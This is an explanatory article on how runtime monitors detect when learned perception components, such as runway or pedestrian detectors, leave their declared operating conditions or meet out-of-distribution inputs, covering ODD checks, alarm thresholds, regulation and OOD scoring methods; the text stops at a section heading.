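# How learned systems detect unfamiliar operating conditions and warn their operators

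## Why a learned system's limits are hard to see

A growing number of machines contain *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Examples include the software that finds a runway in a landing aircraft's camera image and the software that picks out pedestrians for a self-driving car. A learned component works well under some conditions and badly under others, and usually nobody has written down where the boundary lies. Engineers try to reveal that boundary during operation by adding a *runtime monitor*, which watches the component's inputs, internal states or outputs and flags trouble. The flag often goes to a person, such as a pilot, driver or remote operator, who has to notice it and decide what to do.

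In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions a system will meet, so the missing boundary is not simply an oversight. A team that could list everything that makes a runway recognisable, in every light and from every angle, could write the rules by hand instead of training a system.

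### Declared modes and learned behaviour

Older automation has limits too, but its designers know what they built. A classic autopilot has a finite number of *modes*, which *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines as operating states that each have their own behaviours, goals and priorities. One mode holds an altitude and another flies a descent, and the cockpit shows which is active. In the United States, the *Flight guidance system* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires large aircraft to indicate the current mode, any mode that is armed and waiting, and every transition or reversion. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. If the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and auditory warning that is distinct from all others in the cockpit.

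*Flight Director Modes*, a manual page from the avionics maker Garmin, describes how coloured text shows the state of each mode. Armed modes appear in white and active ones in green, and a mode that has just become active appears in inverse colours for ten seconds. If the system loses the sensor data that a mode depends on, it switches to a default mode and a flashing amber label appears.

Pilots sometimes lose track of what their automation is doing. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes *mode confusion* as a mismatch between the operator's mental model of the machine and the machine's actual state. A definition that AeroSafety World (2008) quotes includes both crews who are mistaken about which mode is active and crews who do not fully understand how the automation behaves in certain modes.

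Both situations presuppose a mode that someone can be confused about. A learned runway detector has no such modes. It runs the same computation on every image and outputs a box around what it has marked as the runway, with a confidence number. If the aircraft flies from clear air into haze, the boxes may begin to drift off the runway even though nothing inside the software has switched. A designer can wire an indicator light to an autopilot's mode change because that change is an event in the machine. When a learned component passes from conditions it handles to conditions it does not, the change is in the relation between the machine and the world, so there is no internal event to trigger a light.

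The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, and failing to predict what comes next. With an autopilot, better displays help operators identify the mode, and better training helps them understand and predict its behavior, because that behavior is documented in a manual. A learned component has no equivalent manual. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) notes that such systems contain no apparent rules to inspect, and that even their developers often don't know which features of a situation the system relies on. Users form their own picture of the system's abilities from experience. That picture is often wrong, and it can also go out of date, since retraining may change how the system behaves.

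Testing before deployment only partly closes the gap, because good results on a finite set of test images may be little evidence of how the system will perform on kinds of images missing from the set. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) make this point about another runway-camera model in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. Operators therefore rely on a runtime monitor, which in effect supplies the missing mode display, with "working normally" and "in trouble" as its two modes. Unlike the green text on an autopilot's screen, which shows a state that the software is in, the monitor's warning light shows an estimate that can be wrong.

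### Three regions

The "limits" being estimated can mean at least three different boundaries of a system, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. Dario and colleagues distinguish them using the runway detector, whose output helps other software work out where the aircraft is.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of declared conditions under which a system is designed to function. This detector's ODD requires a runway with distinctive markings, fully visible in the image, in clear daylight with no fog or rain. The aircraft must also be inside an approach cone for exactly one runway, which means it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, descending at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and within set limits of sideways offset, roll, pitch and yaw. People choose these conditions and can write them down before any model exists, and training a better model does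 not change them.

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training images came (loosely, which sorts of image turn up and how often). An input from that distribution is *in-distribution*, and any other is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. This distinction is imprecise in practice because developers have only a finite sample from the distribution, and the sample does not settle whether a particular new image belongs. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, find no generally agreed definition of what makes data OOD.

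The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which one particular model is acceptably correct. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, write it as

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where X is the set of all possible inputs, f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) is the true answer. The subscript matters. Train a second model on the same images and its scope will probably differ, although the ODD and the training distribution have stayed put.

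Someone also has to decide how much error is acceptable. Dario and colleagues count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two cover. A more common tolerance, 0.5, would give the same model a larger scope. The right tolerance depends on the use. Valentin and colleagues study a system that locates particular points on the runway, and an error of more than two pixels can make the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

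Of the three regions, model scope is the one an operator cares about, because it determines whether the answer on the screen is right. Nobody can map its boundary, because that would require the true answer for every possible image, and a system that had those answers during flight would not need the model. Systems use the other two regions as stand-ins because they can check the conditions declared in the ODD and can at least estimate how unusual an image is relative to the training distribution.

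Four images show how the regions come apart.

| Image | Inside the ODD? | In-distribution? | Inside the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear approach to a well-marked runway, found correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same approach in fog | No | No | Depends on the image |
| An unusual runway, found correctly | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ordinary runway, missed | Yes | Yes | No |

The clear approach is what everyone has in mind when they say that the system works.

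Fog lies outside the ODD because the declaration excludes it, regardless of how well the model handles it. If the training images showed only clear weather, fog is also out-of-distribution. Outside the ODD, the designers' assurances no longer apply, but the model may still find the runway. When Dario and colleagues added light artificial fog to their test images, the share on which the detector made an error rose only from about 20% to 24%.

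The unusual runway might be surrounded by pale sand, whereas the training images showed green fields. It has its markings, the day is clear, and the detector still puts the box in the right place. Because of this ability, called *generalisation*, an unfamiliar input is not by itself evidence of a wrong answer.

The ordinary runway is the most troublesome of the four cases. It meets the declared conditions and looks typical of the training images, yet the detector misses it. Dario and colleagues call such a case an in-distribution error. Neither a check of declared conditions nor a test for novelty would be expected to flag it.

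Data collected for training can fall outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region nested inside the ODD, because developers are supposed to collect data that match the declared conditions. But only 7,868 (about 64%) of the 12,212 training images in their own runway-detection dataset fell within the approach cone, and they discarded the rest before training.

Rare inputs are a harder case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign reader in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is clearly outside its ODD. But a European sign may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. Hodge and colleagues count that sign as OOD with respect to the model. On the definition given above, it is in-distribution because it came from the same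 source as all the other signs, so misreading it is an in-distribution error. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model can do badly on rare inputs even if the conditions of use match the conditions of training exactly. In everyday speech, "unfamiliar" covers both the rare sign and the foreign one, so it helps to ask which is meant.

The term "out-of-model-scope" is similarly ambiguous. For Guérin and colleagues, it means that the model's answer is wrong. Valentin and colleagues use it for an image in which the model, judging by its internal activity, has failed to pick up enough task-relevant features. An image could meet one definition and not the other, for instance if the model picks up too few of these features but guesses the right answer.

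### From condition to action

When the aircraft runs into conditions its detector cannot handle, the monitor helps only if every step from the condition to the operator's response works. The *condition* has to affect something the monitor measures. The monitor uses its measurements to compute a *score*, which is meant to rise with the risk of trouble, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a *threshold*. A *display* then has to present the alarm, and the *operator* has to notice it, understand what it is about, and take an *action*, such as breaking off the landing, while there is still time.

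The warning process can fail at any step. A monitor that checks only the aircraft's position will compute a normal score in thick fog, because fog does not move the aircraft. Even when the score is sound, a badly set threshold will lead to missed or false warnings.

Someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the condition it warns of is absent, and a *miss* is a failure to raise one when the condition is present. *Alarm precision* is the share of alarms that are true, known in medicine and statistics as the positive predictive value. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors together on 2,212 test images, with an alarm whenever any of the three flagged the image, and their published rates can be converted into approximate counts.

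| | Detector wrong | Detector right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 215 (true alarms) | 688 (false alarms) | 903 |
| Silence | 232 (misses) | 1,077 | 1,309 |
| Total | 447 | 1,765 | 2,212 |

The monitors caught 215 of the detector's 447 errors, or 48%. They raised 903 alarms in total, so their alarm precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 24%. People often confuse these two figures. A designer can use the 48% to judge how likely an alarm is when the detector is wrong, but an operator who has just heard an alarm needs the 24%, the chance that the detector is wrong. Raising the alarm threshold would remove some of the 688 false alarms, but it would generally also turn some of the 215 true alarms into misses. Alarm precision also depends on how common errors are. The detector in this test was wrong on one image in five, and the same monitors would have lower precision with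 a detector that was seldom wrong.

These counts are meaningful only once we know what the alarm is supposed to warn of. The table assumes that it warns of detector errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the same standard, under which a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from. But roughly 350 of the 688 false alarms came from images that were taken outside the approach cone and that the detector happened to get right. These alarms were false as warnings of a detector error, but all of them were true as warnings that the aircraft had left its declared conditions. A pilot who sees only a light marked "runway detection" cannot tell which warning was intended, which is a problem with the display rather than the threshold.

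Failures in the later links, where the system warns its operator and the operator responds, have killed people. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, as she crossed a road in Arizona away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reported crash investigators' findings that the car's radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, changed its classification several times, and never predicted that her path would cross the car's. A monitor could use such changes to compute a score for how unfamiliar a situation is. But the designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the software had trouble identifying an object. The driver was also distracted, and the designers had included no way to detect this.

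## Checking the declared operating conditions

A program monitors the operational design domain by comparing present conditions with the declared ones and raising an alarm when they differ. This looks like the easiest boundary to monitor because it is the only one that people write down in advance. However, the alarm's meaning depends on what the declared conditions apply to, and the car industry and Europe's aviation regulator define this differently.

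### The vehicle's domain and the component's domain

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering body SAE. Torens, Gupta and colleagues quote its definition in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* and call it by far the most popular. An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed "a given driving automation system or feature thereof". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. For example, a motorway pilot feature might work only on roads with a central barrier.

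The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept much of this wording in its 2024 guidance, but applied the ODD to an "AI/ML constituent", meaning a learned component inside a larger system. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reproduces EASA's definition. EASA uses a separate term, *operational domain* (OD), for the conditions under which the whole system should work.

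A car's motorway pilot might use one trained component to find lane markings and another to read signs. Under SAE's definition, the motorway pilot has one ODD, while under EASA's, each component has its own. If low sun makes the signs unreadable, the sign reader may have left its ODD while the car is still within the conditions declared for the motorway pilot. "Outside the ODD" could then be true under EASA's definition and false under SAE's.

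EASA's definition also covers the range and distribution of each operating parameter, and it allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. Suppose a component's declared heights run from 20 to 50 metres, and nearly all its training images were taken at about 40 metres. A flight that stays at 21 metres passes a range check on every reading, but the distribution of its readings is nothing like the declared one. This definition partly merges the ODD with the training distribution. Dario and colleagues find that engineers likewise use "ODD monitoring" both for checks on high-level operating parameters and for methods based on data ranges and distributions.

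### A person detector for air taxis

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked through a complete example in flight tests at Cochstedt airport in October 2022. An air taxi must not land while somebody is standing on the landing site, so a neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people. The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

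The team declared one set of conditions for the aircraft and a narrower set for the detector.

| Attribute | Aircraft (OD) | Person detector (ODD) | Reason for the detector's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Height changes how large people appear in the image |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can blur the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | Tilt changes how people look from above |
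| Place | The airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays plain and consistent |
| Light and weather | Daylight, good weather | No separate limit | |

The detector's limits came from the available training data and engineering judgment. Although it is a landing aid, the detector is outside its ODD in the last 20 metres of every landing, while the aircraft is still within its own domain. The detector therefore has to finish its work higher up. Torens, Jünger and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could hover over the site for a few seconds so that the detector could examine the scene several times before the descent continues.

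### From the list to a running monitor

To turn such a table into a monitor, engineers find a sensor for each attribute, write a rule that compares its readings with the declared limits, and run the rule on every new reading. The available sensor may not measure the attribute directly. For example, satellite positioning gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, but the detector's limits are for height above the ground. The DLR software therefore loaded a terrain map and subtracted the ground's elevation at the drone's current position.

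Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated part of the rule-writing. In their tool, an engineer draws the domain as a tree with branches for the environment, static entities such as buildings, and dynamic entities such as the drone. The tree draws on ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for specifying the ODDs of automated driving systems. The engineer attaches limits to the ends of the branches, and a script translates each limit into RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. An RTLola *trigger* is a condition that counts as a violation.

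In their drone example, the engineer enters limits of 20 and 50 metres, with inner warning limits at 25 and 45. The flight log records height above sea level, so the limits have to move up by the height of the airfield, which is 180 metres in the example. With a_t for the altitude reading at time t, the rules become:

violation if a_t < 200 or a_t > 230

warning if a_t < 205 or a_t > 225

An engineer still has to match each attribute in the tree to a column in the log by hand, and mistakes can be hard to spot. A monitor that reads the wrong column, or treats millimetres as metres, will still run without reporting an error, but it will check the wrong values. The fixed offset of 180 metres also works only where the ground is level.

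The team ran the generated rules on logs from drone flights and from a simulated Boeing 737. In the simulation, a script had pushed the autopilot past the declared limits. During the Cochstedt flights, an RTLola interpreter on the drone's computer checked height, speed and camera angle. Rules can also use earlier readings. For example, one monitor started a timer at each point on the planned route and flagged the drone when it took too long to reach the next point.

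To test whether the declared limits mattered, the DLR team deliberately exceeded at least one of them on six of the twelve flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The researchers then labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Across all flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of the boxes it drew were correct. When the researchers excluded images from outside the ODD, those figures rose to 87% and 96%.

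The ODD limits had identified many of the images on which nobody should rely on the detector, but the detector itself had not improved. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether the team put the limits in the right place, because flights at 80 metres cannot show whether performance drops sharply at 50 metres or declines gradually from 30. Inside the ODD, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, and a monitor that checks only height, speed, angle and place cannot catch those misses.

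In this design, a pilot decides how to respond. When the monitor rejects images, a warning light comes on and a counter shows how many it has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image and can look for people directly. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot in these tests.

### Warning before the boundary

A plain limit check raises its alarm only after the aircraft has crossed the limit, which is late if a person then needs several seconds to look up, understand the situation and act. An inner warning limit gives earlier notice, but how much earlier depends on the aircraft's speed. The drone has a warning limit at 45 metres and an outer limit at 50, so the operator gets five seconds of warning if it climbs at 1 metre per second and one second if it climbs at 5 metres per second.

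A monitor can instead estimate when the crossing will happen. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, extrapolate a system's future states from its recent ones, without knowing how its controller works. They estimate rates of change from the differences between successive readings and put them into a Taylor expansion, a standard formula for projecting a smooth curve forward. Suppose that three height readings, one second apart, are 40, 41 and 43 metres. The latest change is 2 metres, and it is 1 metre larger than the change before it. A simple version of the forecast for k seconds ahead is then

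43 + 2k + ½k²

which passes 50 metres after a little over two seconds. The drone has not yet reached its 45-metre warning limit, so the forecast gives an earlier alarm than the fixed rule would.

Extrapolation suits quantities that change smoothly and that a sensor measures directly. For cases where the signs of trouble are less direct, Hazem Torfah, a researcher in runtime monitoring, and colleagues developed a method that trains the monitor itself. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, the monitor learns to predict from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. Engineers first formally specify what counts as trouble, such as a car drifting out of its lane. They run the system many times in a simulator, recording only what the monitor could observe in real operation, and train a classifier to predict from those observations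 whether trouble will follow. They then look for simulated runs that the classifier gets wrong and use them to refine it, a procedure known as counterexample-guided refinement.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a version in which the classifier is a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, and predicts only up to a fixed time ahead. The definition of trouble can refer to events that the system under test cannot observe, because the simulator tracks everything. For example, the tree might learn that a certain sequence of small steering corrections tends to come before a lane departure on a wet road, even if the car has no sensor for wetness.

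These researchers use "ODD" in yet another sense, to mean the set of conditions under which using the component does not endanger the system. Their method is meant to discover this set, which nobody declares beforehand. A learned monitor may therefore find a dangerous combination of conditions that each look harmless in a table of limits. But the monitor is also learned, with false alarms and misses of its own, and it was trained on a simulator that may leave out something important.

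### What regulators ask for at the boundary

Carmakers have had explicit time limits for a handover since 2021, when UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping took effect. When the car approaches a planned event that the system cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue a *takeover request*, a signal asking the driver to resume control. The original text requires the request to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, the request must come as soon as the system detects the event. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the request unless there is a severe failure.

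At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 360 metres during a ten-second handover. If the system detects fog only when the car enters it, the whole handover will take place in fog.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader framework for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A legal notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object to the resulting regulation (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

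The framework also includes a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation's January draft required manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, the driving system must also manage transitions between automated and manual driving and carry out safe fallback manoeuvres when needed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises wording that SAE proposed in April 2026 for the accompanying guidance. Under that wording, a vehicle that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules as it does so, whether or not the feature driving it relies on a person as a fallback.

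These texts give manufacturers more flexibility than Regulation 157 does. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on a *safety case*, a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe.

In its 2024 aviation guidance, EASA asks for a monitor that checks whether a component's inputs are within the declared ranges and distributions. It also asks designers to inform the user about unsafe operating conditions in time for corrective action, but doesn't specify how much time that is. Torens, Jünger and colleagues discuss one way to meet EASA's risk-mitigation objectives, by disabling the component's output outside its operational design domain and passing the task to a recovery system. Such a system also needs a rule for whether the component may come back on when conditions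 return to normal. If it may not, one brief excursion outside the domain leaves the pilot without the component for the rest of the flight.

### Where the written list gives out

These checks depend on engineers being able to measure each declared condition. The DLR team has no sensor for its "good weather" condition. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give the example of road surfaces, where writing "cobblestone" into an ODD is much easier than building a sensor that can distinguish it from concrete. Sometimes engineers can define an attribute they can't measure directly in terms of others they can. One proposed ODD language lets them define light rain as rain whose droplet size and rate are both below set limits. They can also use weather reports from outside the vehicle, or measure something else as a stand-in. The DLR geofence is partly a stand-in, since a drone that stays over the airfield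 will mostly see plain ground. But if a lorry parks there, the background changes and the drone still passes the position check.

A more general approach is to reason about what the sensors might be missing. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses the example of an aircraft approaching a runway where there may be vehicles, with an imperfect perception system looking for them. Given a series of sensor readings o, the monitor should raise an alarm exactly when

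Σ_s d(s) · μ(o | s) · r(s) > λ

Here s is one possible history of the aircraft and its surroundings, d(s) is the probability of that history, μ(o | s) is the probability that it would produce the readings o, r(s) is its risk, and λ is the threshold. A vehicle that the cameras often miss still adds to the total, because some histories that fit the readings contain it. The result is only as good as the probabilities used to compute it, which have to come from data or a model of the sensors.

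When there is no usable measurement, Torens, Gupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can safely use the learned component, because nobody can determine whether the system is inside its ODD. They apply the same reasoning to a failed sensor. A monitor that follows this rule needs a third output besides "inside" and "outside", because if it treated a missing reading as normal, it would give no warning just when it had stopped working.

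The runway detector's ODD excludes fog, but fog thickens gradually, so even with a good sensor, engineers must choose a threshold, such as 1,000 metres of visibility. The detector is unlikely to work at 1,001 metres and fail at 999, so in setting the threshold the designers are deciding how far their assurances extend. Visibility that wavers around 1,000 metres will also switch the alarm rapidly on and off, which engineers call *chattering*. A common remedy is to raise the alarm below 1,000 metres and clear it only above, say, 1,200. Because EASA allows for dependencies between parameters, a designer could also permit lower visibility at short range, where the runway fills more of the image.

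A monitor built from a table of limits treats any condition missing from the table as permitted. Treating every unlisted condition as prohibited would be useless, because every real scene contains something that nobody listed. Training a monitor on simulated outcomes helps with unforeseen combinations of conditions, but only if the simulator includes each of those conditions.

On the last Cochstedt flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens to imitate a sensor fault, then flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Height, speed and angle were all within their limits, but the detector was receiving blurred images. A check on the images themselves could have exposed the problem. After interviewing perception experts, the team had chosen to measure each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast)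 and quantity of edges. The tape barely changed the first three, but the edge score never rose above 0.01 with the tape on, compared with at least 0.1 in the other flights.

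## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The edge score revealed the tape at Cochstedt by falling far below its usual range, so nobody had to anticipate tape. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection builds on the same idea. A monitor compares each new input, or something a model computes from it, with the training data, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. Designers don't have to list every possible problem, but they must choose how to measure the difference, and the monitor will miss inputs that are unusual in ways this measure doesn't capture.

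### What can change

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation between an input x and its correct answer y, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and now has to work at night, when the same things look different. Faults can also cause covariate shift, such as a camera that starts to blur or a software module that treats temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Gaps in the training data can cause it too, since some scenes are too dangerous or expensive to collect.

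In *semantic shift*, new things appear. If a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs receives a photograph of a goose, any answer it gives will be wrong because neither label is correct, whereas it may still be right about a dark photograph of a dog. The border between the two shifts is not sharp. Dario and colleagues also count new attributes of known things as semantic shift, and a runway with markings in an unusual colour could arguably count as either.

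Some shifts involve no unfamiliar inputs. In *label shift*, the correct answers change in frequency, for example when a car moves to a city with many more cyclists. In *concept shift*, p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, changes. If a country gives an existing road marking a new meaning, the camera images stay the same, so comparing inputs with the training data cannot reveal the problem.

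### Simple properties of the image

The easiest scores to understand are measurements of the image itself. Dario and colleagues built a monitor for their runway detector from the same four properties that the Cochstedt team measured. They measured each property on all the training images, fitted a curve to the values, and set an accepted range by cutting off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. During operation, the monitor flags an image if any of the four values lies outside its range. An engineer can see why the monitor flagged an image, for example because it was too dark, and the check runs before the detector does.

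On the ordinary test images, this monitor flagged about 20% of the images the detector got wrong and 19% of those it got right, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an error. The test runways were all new to the detector, so many of the flagged images may have been unusual in ways that didn't cause errors.

The monitor did better on images the researchers had damaged, though not consistently. It flagged every image with medium defocus blur, which had raised the detector's error rate from 20% to 42%. Medium blur that imitates frosted glass raised the error rate to 39%, but the monitor flagged only 19% of those images, the same share as for undamaged images. Four averages over a whole image leave out a great deal. They are even less suited to detecting semantic shift, because a photo of a goose can have the same brightness as a photo of a dog.

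### Scores from a classifier's outputs

A classifier's last step offers something closer to content. For each class i, the network computes a number z_i called a *logit*, which is larger the more strongly the network favours that class. The *softmax* function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these, and a monitor can flag inputs for which it is low. The *energy* score uses the same logits differently:

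E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here a higher energy, meaning a less negative one, marks a more unfamiliar input. (The general formula includes a temperature setting, which is 1 here. Some papers reverse the sign so that high scores mean "familiar".)

The cat-and-dog classifier might produce logits of 10 and 8 for one input and 2 and 0 for another. For the first, the softmax probability of "cat" is exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(8)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(10) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The second input has the same probability, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 2 both times.

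| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 0.88 | −10.1 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | −2.1 |

The energy score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. With a threshold of −5, the monitor would accept the first image and flag the second. A plausible reading is that the network detected strong evidence for both animals in the first image and little evidence for either in the second.

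That reading isn't guaranteed to be correct. The usual training loss for classifiers depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number to both logits leaves the loss unchanged. The loss also doesn't directly push down the logits of unfamiliar images. When energy works, it is because of how the network happens to behave, which can differ between networks.

### Distances between features

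Other scores use the *feature vector* φ(x), the list of numbers that a network computes from an image x shortly before its logits. If familiar images of dogs produce feature vectors that cluster together, a monitor can measure how far a new image's vector lies from the cluster.

Plain distance is a poor measure if the cluster is long and thin. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by using the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features spread and vary together:

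M(x) = min_c √[ (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) ]

If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, an input 4 units from the average along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 4, which is very unusual. An input 4 units from the average along the second has a distance of only 0.8.

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a single oval cloud of feature vectors. If the vectors form a ring instead, their average lies in the empty middle, so an input there has a distance near zero and is classed as typical. The *nearest-neighbour distance* makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance from φ(x) to the k-th closest feature vector in the training data, which is large for an input in the middle of the ring. However, the monitor has to store the training feature vectors and search them for every new input.

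Both distances can detect only differences that the features preserve. Learning to separate cats from dogs does not require a network to represent what distinguishes a goose, so it may place a goose among the dogs. Dario and colleagues would not call these scores OOD monitors, and they also exclude softmax and energy scores. An unusual feature vector may come from an unusual image or from a network error on an ordinary one, and the score does not distinguish between the two. They group such scores with monitors that learn normal patterns of internal activity.

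### Why likelihood can mislead

A *generative model* learns the distribution of the training images, and some kinds can compute the probability density p(x) that they assign to any image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that flagging images with a low density, apparently the most direct test, can fail completely.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports tests of a generative model called Glow. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then given SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Likelihood was measured in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the count of numbers that make up an image (3,072 here). Lower values mean higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers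 averaged 2.39, so the model assigned much higher likelihood to the house numbers, a gap of about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and averaging the likelihoods from five separately trained Glow models did not fix the problem. A model trained on the house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this perfectly. If other data have mean 0 and variance v, the model's average log density for them is

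−½ log(2π) − v/2

which is higher for smaller v. Data with a variance of 0.5 therefore beat the training data, because they stay closer to the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues found much the same relation between their two collections. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the training distribution. The researchers could raise an image's likelihood just by making it greyer, and images of a single uniform colour scored highest of all. Their mathematical analysis is an approximation and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but it does fit these results.

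A region can have high probability density but contain few samples, because probability also depends on the region's volume. In 3,072 dimensions, a standard normal distribution has its highest density at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, where there is far more space. A sample at the centre would be extremely unusual despite its high density. A monitor that checked only for low likelihood would therefore be unreliable even with a perfect generative model. Nalisnick and colleagues note that other researchers had got better results by changing the score or by including some images from other datasets in training.

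### What can be learned from familiar data alone

Most detectors are trained without examples of the inputs they will have to reject. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when familiar examples alone are enough. They fix a class of possible detectors and a collection of situations, each with one distribution of familiar inputs and another of unfamiliar ones. They call detection *learnable* if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can produce a detector whose performance is arbitrarily close to that of the best detector in the class in every situation.

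For any non-trivial class of detectors, no algorithm can learn to detect foreign inputs, meaning those drawn from a different distribution than the training data, in every possible situation, because the two distributions can overlap. When the same image could have come from either one, the best verdict depends on how common foreign inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that.

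Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable, even when familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap, if the class of possible detectors meets three conditions. The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that its detectors can label in every possible way. At least one detector in the class rejects any given input. There is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the class can accept. Ordinary neural networks generally meet all three conditions when the inputs are continuous. Detection is difficult because a finite sample leaves gaps, which might hold either familiar inputs that the sample missed or foreign ones, and the training data could be identical in both cases.

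These theorems concern guarantees across a collection of situations, so they don't show that a given detector will fail on a given runway. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under some conditions. For example, when the input space is bounded and there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector in the class can come close to the best performance both on the familiar inputs and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them.

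Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the algorithm can use any detector and any number of examples. But detection becomes learnable if the familiar and foreign inputs are always more than some fixed distance τ apart. Their general procedure then amounts to accepting an input if it lies within τ of a training example, which is the nearest-neighbour test with k = 1. The number of examples needed may still vary without limit from one familiar distribution to another, unless the familiar inputs also occupy a region of bounded size.

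The theory therefore supports detection when there is a clear gap between the training data and the new inputs, but much less so when the new inputs come arbitrarily close to the training data.

### Near and far in the benchmarks

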